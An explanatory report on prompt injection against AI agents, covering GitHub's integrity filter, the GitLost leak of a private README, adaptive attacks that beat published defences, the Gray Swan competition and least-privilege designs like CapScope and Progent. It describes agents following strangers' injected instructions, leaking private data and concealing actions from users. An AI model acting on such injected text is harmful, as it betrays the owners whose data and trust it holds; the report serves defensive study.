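The contractor's issue therefore drops to none. Reactions follow the same pattern, according to GitHub Next. One maintainer's disapproving reaction overrides another's approving one, and the block list overrides everything, so the order favours caution.

Public repositories have had a default minimum of "approved" since a release on 17 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. Private repositories have no filter unless someone sets one. At first, the public default did not apply to workflows that logged in as a GitHub App, one of several ways to authenticate. A release on 21 March ended that exemption, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

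### A triage agent at two settings

A public project might use a triage agent to label open issues and answer simple questions, with "human-reviewed" as the project's approval label. The table shows what the agent sees at the default minimum, "approved", and at the lower minimum, "unapproved".

| Item | Its level | Seen at "approved"? | Seen at "unapproved"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's pull request that a maintainer merged last month | merged | Yes | Yes |
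| A crash report by a maintainer | approved | Yes | Yes |
| A newcomer's bug report with the label "human-reviewed" | approved | Yes | Yes |
| A feature request by someone whose code the project has merged before | unapproved | No | Yes |
| A newcomer's report of the same crash | none | No | No |
| A newcomer's comment under the maintainer's crash report | none | No | No |

At "approved", the agent does not receive the feature request, the newcomer's crash report or the newcomer's comment. If a maintainer asks how many people have reported the crash, the agent will count one. The gateway returns only a shorter list, so the agent may confidently give a wrong answer. The maintainer can find the missing items in the log.

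Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" restores only the feature request. Its author has no authority to direct the agent, and may have earned the higher level by correcting a single spelling mistake. At this setting, the agent therefore reads untrusted text and still misses the text from the newcomer who found the same crash.

GitHub's advice on triage is inconsistent. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to running agents on a public project, recommends the "unapproved" setting for a triage agent and says the agent "sees all incoming content", including posts by untrusted users. But the guide's list of levels puts people with no prior relationship to the project at "none", and the "unapproved" setting hides their posts. A maintainer who follows the guide may never learn from the agent about a newcomer's first bug report. This may be why GitHub elsewhere tells workflow authors to turn the filter off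 for triage that needs everyone's posts.

### Limits of the filter

The system depends on maintainers' endorsements, as GitHub Next acknowledges. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the gateway will rate the attacker's comments as approved. Other maintainers can add the account to the block list, but only after they notice the takeover. Maintainers can also endorse comments carelessly. Where reactions are switched on, a maintainer's thumbs-up meant as thanks would raise a comment's level.

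Integrity filtering also does not control which private data the agent can read. Everything in a private repository is rated at least "approved", so the default minimum lets all of it through. A separate setting lists the repositories the agent may open. If the author leaves it out, GitHub allows every repository the agent's token can reach. In a case like GitLost, even the strictest filter on strangers' posts could help only by hiding the stranger's issue, and the private files would still be readable.

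The filter also does not stop an agent from copying private text into a public comment. GitHub Next writes that the system tracks which private repository the data came from but does not yet block leaks between repositories. That may no longer be fully true. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, lets workflow authors opt out of default checks on data moving from private to public places, which implies that such checks existed by then. The gateway's documentation, GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, also describes policies that restrict where agents can write. These controls use secrecy labels, which are separate from the integrity levels.

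The filter's most basic limit is that it can only show or hide an item. Under the principle, a stranger's bug report should be able to inform the agent without directing it, but the filter has no setting for that. Some agents can work without strangers' text. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, reads issue comments only from people with write access to the repository. A triage agent needs strangers' text because most of the reports it sorts come from them. GitHub's guide relies on safe outputs to make the filter's lower setting acceptable, but a triage agent usually needs permission to comment, and in GitLost the private text leaked through a permitted comment.

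## Why models and filters do not reliably separate instructions from data

A triage agent has to read strangers' posts. GitHub's filter can only show or hide a post, so it cannot protect the agent from instructions inside the posts it shows. Developers try to catch those instructions by training the model, marking outside text in the prompt, or running a classifier, which is a separate model that sorts text into harmless and suspicious. These defences stop many attacks, but an attacker who adapts the text to the defence often still gets through.

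### Training, marking and classifying

Developers can teach a model to rank instructions by source by training it on examples in which the sources conflict and rewarding it for following the one with more authority. In OpenAI's ranking, for example, text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. The research systems StruQ and Meta SecAlign use a narrower version, training the model to treat one part of its input as data and ignore any instructions there.

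Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it is less likely to obey a command in a tool result. It does not add a step that checks where a sentence came from. The model still has to classify whether a sentence is an instruction and whose it is, and it can get this wrong when a stranger's text resembles an operator's.

Some defences change the prompt without changing the model. In a scheme called Spotlighting, software marks the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last. The marks are accurate because the software that adds them knows which tool returned the text. But they only give the model another clue, and it may still follow instructions in the marked text because marking, unlike a parameterised query, does not enforce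 the separation between instructions and data.

A classifier reads a tool result before the agent does, and either blocks it or removes the suspicious part. PIGuard, PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI are small language models whose makers trained them on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. DataFilter uses a language model to clean the text and pass on the rest. Unlike training or marking, a classifier can keep an injection from ever reaching the agent. (Developers also use classifiers to screen what an agent sends out, which is a way of restricting output channels.)

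Screening input with a classifier only moves the judgement to a second model, which often has less information than the first. A classifier given only a tool result has no record of what the user asked for or what the text's author is allowed to request. If it is strict enough to block the issue in GitLost, it will also block many real requests from colleagues. Any text it lets through enters the agent's prompt like any other text.

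MELON, another research system, is designed to detect injections without judging their wording. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute, such as a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request probably did not cause it, and MELON treats the tool result as an injection. The test still depends on how a model behaves, which an attacker can influence in both runs.

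### Why fixed attack texts flatter a defence

Researchers usually summarise a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For years, most measured this rate with a fixed list of attack texts. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, includes hand-written attacks of this kind, and many defences had attack success rates close to zero against them.

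Such a score measures how well a defence handles texts written without that defence in mind. A real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, which means responding to the defence by writing a new text or rewriting an old one until it works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. Some of the defences were for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

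All of the approaches above did badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign's rate rose from 2% to 96%, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case the researchers tried. MELON let through 76% of attacks by an automated attacker that did not know how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker knew.

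The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Collectively, the participants beat all of a selection of scenarios and defences, while the automated search beat 69% of the same selection. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against human attackers.

These tests are deliberately harsh. The attacker had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, could see the classifier's confidence score after each try. Security researchers make such assumptions because a defence should work even against attackers with ample resources and information. A casual attacker on GitHub has much less of both. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how often this would happen to an ordinary project.

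Testing on a fixed list can also overstate a defence's effectiveness in less obvious ways. If developers trained a classifier on texts like those in the list, a good score may only mean that it has learned what those texts look like. The score may also reflect the underlying model's resistance to attack rather than the defence. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work very well.

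Researchers made the same mistake with image-recognition systems, where many defences seemed robust until somebody adapted the attack to them. Ma and colleagues recall that a later study broke 13 defences whose makers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. A defence that has passed such tests may therefore still be weak, because the testers may not have tried very hard to break it. Nasr and colleagues write that an experiment can fail to break a defence but cannot prove that it is robust.

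### AutoDojo

AutoDojo, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, makes adaptive testing practical to repeat. It covers ten defences, five models and six suites of simulated tasks: banking, Slack messaging, travel, GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. Its automated attacker is much weaker than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The only feedback it receives is whether an attempt worked, it has no information about which defence is in use, and it gets at most six rounds per target.

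That was enough to change the ranking of the defences. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The table shows this and other results from the two studies.

| Defence | Approach | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
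| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Protect AI's detector | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Cleaning by a language model | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The table does not show that the classifiers work better than the trained and marked models, because the two studies used very different attackers. Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and their stronger attacker succeeded 71% of the time. Against Protect AI's detector it succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 15.4% in AutoDojo. Changing the defence, the model or the attacker can change an attack success rate a great deal.

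The model affects the result as much as the attacker does. When Ma and colleagues put PIGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists injection better than GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time. PIGuard also helped on GPT-4o-mini, where the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and the classifier prevented nearly half of those successes. That is still far less protection than a reader would expect from the score of 0.0% alone.

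Filters can also stop agents from finishing ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues found that when nobody was attacking the agents, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the number of tasks the agents could finish by a quarter to a half on every model, because the detectors removed harmless text that the agents needed.

DRIFT, a defence that limits which actions an agent may take, also asks a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Attackers could target that judgement, and on GPT-4o-mini the attack success rate rose from 2.6% with fixed attacks to 6.4% with adaptive ones. Both figures are low, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 the defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to what the user's request needs, resisted attacks better and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

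### Requests that leave the action open

How the user words the request turned out to matter as well. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had left to outside text:

- In a fully specified request, the user names the action and all its details, as in changing an address to one given in the message.
- In a "param-open" request, the user names the action but leaves details to a document, as in paying the bill in a certain file.
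- In an "action-open" request, the user leaves the action itself to outside text, as in doing everything on a to-do list at some web address.

Action-open requests, the least precise kind, were the most vulnerable. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more precise kinds. Filters seemed to close this gap when the attacks were fixed, but it reappeared under adaptive attacks. With the PIGuard filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded on 54.2% of action-open requests and 17.3% of fully specified ones.

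A filter looks for text that reads like an instruction. When the user has asked the agent to carry out every item on a list, each item is a kind of instruction, and a harmful one may look no different from the rest. A person who knew the user might notice that the item was odd, but a filter that has only the text has little evidence to distinguish it from the others.

Many useful requests are imprecise. "Sort out the open issues" lets whoever wrote the issues determine most of what the agent does. "Give each open issue one label from this list" would be safer, but would leave the maintainer to do the rest of the sorting. Ma and colleagues note that people typically use agents for less precise tasks because they want to avoid spelling everything out. An agent's average score on precise tasks will therefore tend to be better than its record in daily use.

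### The Gray Swan competition

Human attackers are more inventive than automated ones. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in partnership with several model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

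Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using ordinary tools (4.8%) than against agents writing code (2.5%). A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

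The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound because participants had advantages a real attacker would lack. They could read the conversation that led up to the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. An attacker would struggle to learn either about a stranger's email assistant, but could learn more about a workflow on a public repository.

In one respect, however, the competition was harder for attackers than a real theft of data, because in almost every scenario an attempt counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in roughly half of those. The 16% may be the more relevant figure for leaks, since an attacker who wants private code may not care whether the agent tells the user after posting the code in a public comment.

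The competition's researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list made mostly of attacks that beat weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, even if a smaller set of attacks could beat it.

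The organisers planned to repeat the competition because any fixed set of attacks goes out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

### Results in the developers' own reports

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The newer figures are much better than those of 2025. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result yet on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. The gap matters for an agent that reads strangers' posts, because about one indirect attack in 35 gets through, compared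 with one direct attack in 10,000.

The same gap appeared in the previous generation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came through the chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon as showing that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from the Gray Swan arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. People wrote those attacks against other models, so the newer models face a fixed list. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues found that frontier models, including some that do well on public benchmarks, still follow injected instructions when a sufficiently capable attacker adapts the attacks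 to the model.

The 97.13% and "fewer than 1%" figures come from different attacks on different tasks, perhaps with different safeguards switched on, so they are not evidence that Gemini 4 Argon is about three times as safe as GPT-6 Sol.

Even for a single model, the measured success rate of attacks can vary more than ninefold depending on which attacks are counted. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition, where the count includes every failed experiment by every participant. The rate was 2.5% for attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected because those attacks had already worked on at least one model. In a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

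The setting can make an even larger difference. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface by itself, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that read only the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of giving the model a web browser.

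Scores like these also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than six weeks after the results for GPT-6 Sol. To compare models, a buyer needs each one tested with the same attacker, tasks and number of attempts, which a shared competition provides but separate system cards do not.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly can have a good chance of succeeding even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

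If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives some values.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The table also shows why better training is useful. An attacker needs about ten times as many attempts against a model that follows injected instructions 0.1% of the time as against one that follows them 1% of the time. That will deter some attackers. Others can automate the attempts, or leave one text where thousands of agents will read it, so that each reading is another attempt.

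Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

Treating the average attack success rate as an independent chance on each attempt overstates the danger when the weakness is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if an attacker makes all 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task, the chance is still 1%, because repeating an attack on any of the 99 safe tasks never works.

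Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern. From a success rate of 4.7% at the first attempt, the formula predicts about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. The same happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface. With a first-attempt rate of 17.8%, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Some test cases evidently resisted repeated attacks, but with attackers still succeeding in 57% of cases, the safeguards are far from reliable.

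The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, because the 50th attempt may then be much better than the first. Fixed attacks had a 0.0% success rate against PIGuard, so the formula predicts no successes however many times the attacker tries, but six rounds of adaptation raised the rate to 28.0%. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models began to climb faster after a few thousand attempts, probably because participants had found an approach that worked and were reusing it.

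Repeating an attack can also help the attacker, since models do not always respond to the same text in the same way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. An attack that fails once may likewise succeed on a later attempt.

For these reasons, an attack success rate measured after 100 or 200 attempts by an adaptive attacker is much more informative than one calculated from the first-attempt rate. A system card that gives only a single-attempt figure leaves out most of what a defender needs to know.

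### Is a filter that stops 95% of attacks worth having?

Willison argues that a filter stopping 95% of attacks fails as security, and the arithmetic supports him. If 5% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. An attacker who wants one company's code will look for attacks the filter misses, whereas most spammers do not care which messages arrive, so stopping 95% of spam is still useful. Developers of ordinary software also have defences that do not work by percentages, such as the parameterised query, and would not accept a database defence that let through one attack in 20.

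Recognising injected instructions can still be useful as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues broke every classifier they tested, but still call classifiers a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Dziemian and colleagues similarly conclude from the competition that developers should keep training models, but also limit what agents can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling their actions.

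Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what else protects the data. Willison objects to products that people buy so they can safely give an agent private data, strangers' text and a way to send messages out. The researchers describe a filter in a system where other limits still hold if the filter fails.

One successful attack on the agent in GitLost publishes a private file, and nobody can reliably take it back. A filter would mostly affect how long the attacker needed to succeed. If the agent's token covered only the public repository, a successful attack might produce a wrong label or a silly comment, which a maintainer could undo in a minute. An imperfect filter would be enough there, because blocking 95% of attacks would save the maintainer 95% of the trouble.

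A filter is also more useful if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If it catches 19 attempts in 20 and the maintainer blocks the sender after the first alarm, the attacker has little more than a 5% chance of success. But this works only if someone reads the alarms and the attacker cannot return under another name, which is easy on GitHub because new accounts are free. An attacker may also be able to practise somewhere the maintainer cannot see.

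The filters that did best against fixed attacks in AutoDojo also prevented the agent from finishing a large share of its normal tasks. A maintainer whose agent can only mislabel public issues might reasonably decide that such a filter does more damage than the attacks. Training the model to recognise injections is a better option, since it need not remove any text from what the agent reads. Even so, the agent should have only permissions whose misuse its owner could accept when an attack fools the model.

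## Least privilege: limiting what an agent can read and do

Since an attack may fool the model, an agent's owner has to decide beforehand how much a fooled agent could do. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the rule of least privilege for such decisions in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Least privilege depends on it, because a narrow permission achieves little if a program can reach the same data by an unchecked route.

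### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. They could name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

UT Austin's *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes a compiler that had permission to write to the system's billing file because it recorded how much computer time each customer used. Customers could not write to that file themselves, but they could name it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would then overwrite the bills. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write to the file.

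The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources. The administrator let it write to the billing file, and the customer let it write to the customer's own files. It became confused because the customer's request didn't specify which authority the compiler should use for each file name.

An agent that holds its owner's token fits this description. It acts with the owner's access, but text from both the owner and strangers shapes its requests. In the GitHub MCP case, a stranger's post prompted the agent to read private repositories that the owner was allowed to read but the stranger was not.

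The slides' remedy for the compiler is called a capability. The customer opens a file and passes the compiler a handle to it instead of its name. The handle both identifies the file and carries the right to use it, so a customer who cannot open the billing file has no handle to pass. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) traces the idea to a 1966 paper. The idea only partly carries over to agents, because a stranger's issue can mention a private repository without supplying the right to open it, and the agent may then use the owner's right instead.

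Bouras and colleagues also recall the computer scientists Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. A permission is access that the rules grant directly, while authority covers everything a person can bring about, including by getting others to use their own permissions. In GitLost, a stranger would have had no permission to read the private repository but enough authority to obtain its README, because the agent would fetch and publish it. A settings page lists only permissions, so to find out what a stranger could obtain, an owner has to look at who can get text to the agent and what the agent can reach.

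The same thing can happen between agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes confused deputies in systems where one agent can ask another, with more permissions, to act for it. The paper compares this to an Android app that has no permission to see the phone's location but gets it through the system's settings app.

### GitHub's settings

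GitHub Agentic Workflows offers most of the practical ways to narrow an agent's access. The table shows what each one limits and what a successful injection could still do.

| Setting | What it limits | What a fooled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Default token | The agent can reach only the repository it runs in | Anything the token allows in that repository |
| Read-only access | The agent cannot change data with that token | Read all the data the token covers and pass it on by another route |
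| Short-lived token | A stolen token stops working when the job ends | Misuse the token during the job |
| Separate tokens for each tool | A tool for reading cannot use the access meant for posting | Read with one tool and post with another |
| Secrets outside the agent's container | The agent cannot copy the token | Use the token through its normal tools |
| List of permitted repositories | The agent cannot open repositories that are not on the list | Read everything in those that are |

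According to a February 2026 copy of GitHub's guide to tokens, the default token can open only the current repository. An author who needs more access can create a personal access token and choose either specific repositories or "All repositories". The guide advises making such tokens expire within 90 days. For production, it recommends tokens from a GitHub App instead. The system creates these tokens when a job starts and revokes them when the job ends, even if the job fails. They cover only the current repository unless the author lists others.

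A short token lifetime mainly protects against theft. A stolen personal access token may work for weeks, while a stolen app token soon expires. But in GitLost, the agent misused valid access during an ordinary run, so the attack needed no stolen token and would have worked even if the agent's token had expired a minute later.

An agent that can run commands might find credentials, such as access tokens, in configuration files or logs. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container, an isolated part of the machine, and keeps the tokens in other containers. A gateway holds the tokens for MCP servers, and a proxy holds the one for the model's provider. The agent sends its requests through them without seeing the tokens. GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine. As a compromise, it lets the agent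 read the machine's files but not change them, and hides the contents of selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

A list of permitted repositories would have stopped GitLost if it had left out the private one. However, GitHub's guide for public projects uses an example pattern that matches every repository in an organisation. That keeps the agent away from other organisations' code, but Noma's public and private repositories belonged to the same organisation.

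Read-only access did not prevent the leak either. It protects a repository from changes, but the agent only had to read the private repository, because a separate job posted the comment. Bouras and colleagues note that, in general, a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

### Predicting what a task needs

Fixed permissions suit a workflow that does the same job every time. A general assistant might summarise a contract and later update a customer's record, so a token that covers both tasks gives it more access than either one requires. Scoping by task means giving the agent only the permissions required for its current request.

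A person or program must decide what access the request needs. If that decision is made before the agent has read anything, no outsider's text can influence it, but little information is available. The decision can be better informed once the agent has read the relevant documents, but an outsider may have written some of what it read.

Noyan (September 2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested choosing an agent's permissions early, from the task description alone. The study used 600 synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company. Each request had a label listing the smallest set of permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests to predict these permissions and tested it on the other 100. An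 agent received a permission if the model predicted it and the department's role also allowed it.

To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31, and calculated the percentage of that total each method withheld from an average task. Limiting agents to their department's role withheld 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

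Withholding a permission raises this score even if the task needs it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The combined system withheld at least one needed permission on 23 of the 100 test tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use should do this on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 0.90. No setting of the model met both conditions. A much larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission on only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42%.

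All the requests were legitimate, so the study does not show how the method would perform under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the model would grant too much if an attacker had influenced the task description. This is a serious limit for triage, where a stranger's issue may make up most of the task description.

### Testing whether a permission is necessary

A developer can take a permission away and see whether the agent still succeeds, instead of predicting what the task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check rule files, which give coding agents standing instructions for a repository. An attacker who can change a rule file can make an agent seek access unrelated to its work.

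Aletheia works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the requests in the rule file into a list of permissions, such as reading a particular file or connecting to a particular address.
2. The agent carries out a task in a sandbox that allows everything on the list.
3. The agent starts again from the same copy of the project, with the same rule file but without one of the permissions. Aletheia repeats this for each permission.
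4. Aletheia runs the same tests on every result. If the work passes both with and without a permission, the task did not need it, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Aletheia also checks that each removal reduced the agent's access, because removing permission to read one file proves nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

In one example, a developer wants an agent to rename a function, but a rule file also tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer. The agent doesn't need a network connection to rename the function correctly.

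Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the study and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost about $0.22 on average. The cost rises with the number of permissions in the file, since a file with ten permissions requires 11 runs.

The perfect score comes from a narrow test. Shi and colleagues used one model and one task, the renaming, which needs so little access that almost any extra permission is easy to identify as unnecessary. A legitimate rule for publishing new versions of a program could look suspicious in the same test. The method also has nothing to remove when a malicious instruction needs only the access that the task already requires. Because Aletheia removes one permission at a time, its results do not give a minimal set of permissions. For example, if an agent has two editing tools that can do the same work, Aletheia can show that each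 is unnecessary on its own, but the agent still needs one of them.

### Different permissions for different agents

Even permissions limited to what a task needs may be broader than each step requires. To fix a bug, an agent has to run tests and edit code, but it does not need permission to edit code while it reads the test results.

CapScope, a system that Bouras and colleagues built, has a coordinating agent that assigns testing to a runner, editing to a patcher and a final check to a verifier. Before any agent reads the contents of a file, a model looks at the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the maximum permissions the whole job could need. Ordinary code checks this proposal and sets it as a fixed limit. When the coordinating agent assigns work, it requests permissions for the helper, and the code grants only those within the limit. The code keeps each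 agent's list of permissions outside the models' prompts and checks every tool call against the calling agent's list.

Suppose one agent, the runner, reads test results but cannot edit source files. A second agent, the patcher, can edit those files, but its task does not include reading test results. If the results contain a false notice that a security key in the source code needs replacing, the runner may treat the notice as genuine, but it cannot change the key.

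Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed injected text in five locations and ran every combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of limits, for 300 runs.

| Limits on the agents | Injected action took effect | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
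| One policy written for the task and shared by every agent | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped, because the injected actions were ordinary for the project and not obviously dangerous. CapScope did not make the model harder to fool. The model still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, but the check almost always stopped it. All three successful attacks came through a file of standing instructions that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that the coordinating agent can grant a helper more access than its work needs, and that injected text can influence what it requests.

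Repeated requests probably account for part of the extra time, since the agents tried a forbidden action more than once in 27 of those 34 runs. Five runs also reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average.

These figures concern unwanted changes to a project, and Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope does not protect confidential data. Every agent in the experiment could read the repository by default, and some search commands could read files outside an agent's permitted folders. A triage agent that needs to keep code private would need further limits.

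### Progent's rules for tool calls

A policy in Progent, one of the defences tested in AutoDojo, lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them. For example, a policy for triage could allow the agent to read files only in the public repository. A program checks each call against the policy before the call runs, and blocks a forbidden call even if a stranger's text has persuaded the model to make it.

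The protection depends on how well the policy is written. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Progent checks only the values a rule mentions. If a rule for bank payments limits the amount but doesn't mention the recipient, the agent can pay anyone.

Writing a careful policy for every request would take a person a long time, so Progent can have a language model write one from the user's request and revise it as the agent works. This makes the defence depend on a model's judgement, which it was meant to avoid. The check itself still applies the rules mechanically, but the model may read an attacker's text in tool results before it revises those rules. In one of Fei and colleagues' experiments, such revisions added a payment to an attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions.

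Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it again in June 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They averaged three runs:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
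|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging because many filters and training methods have failed against adaptive attacks. But the researchers tried only one hand-written adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that it may have been weak. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this type.

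With Progent, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks. The drop in completed tasks was much smaller in AutoDojo. The small model's ability to write policies may explain much of the difference, though the two studies also used different tasks.

### Unknown needs

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the task needs. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by an agent as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, but acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. For example, a triage agent may discover that it needs another file only after reading the bug report. Predicting the required permissions incorrectly can block legitimate work, as in two of CapScope's failed repairs, where the permission ceiling didn't allow the agent to edit the code that needed fixing.

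A policy written for one request also goes out of date when the user asks for something else. Fei and colleagues gave agents two tasks in a row, with no attack. When Progent kept the policy from the first request, the agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions. When it wrote a new policy for each request, they completed it in 41.

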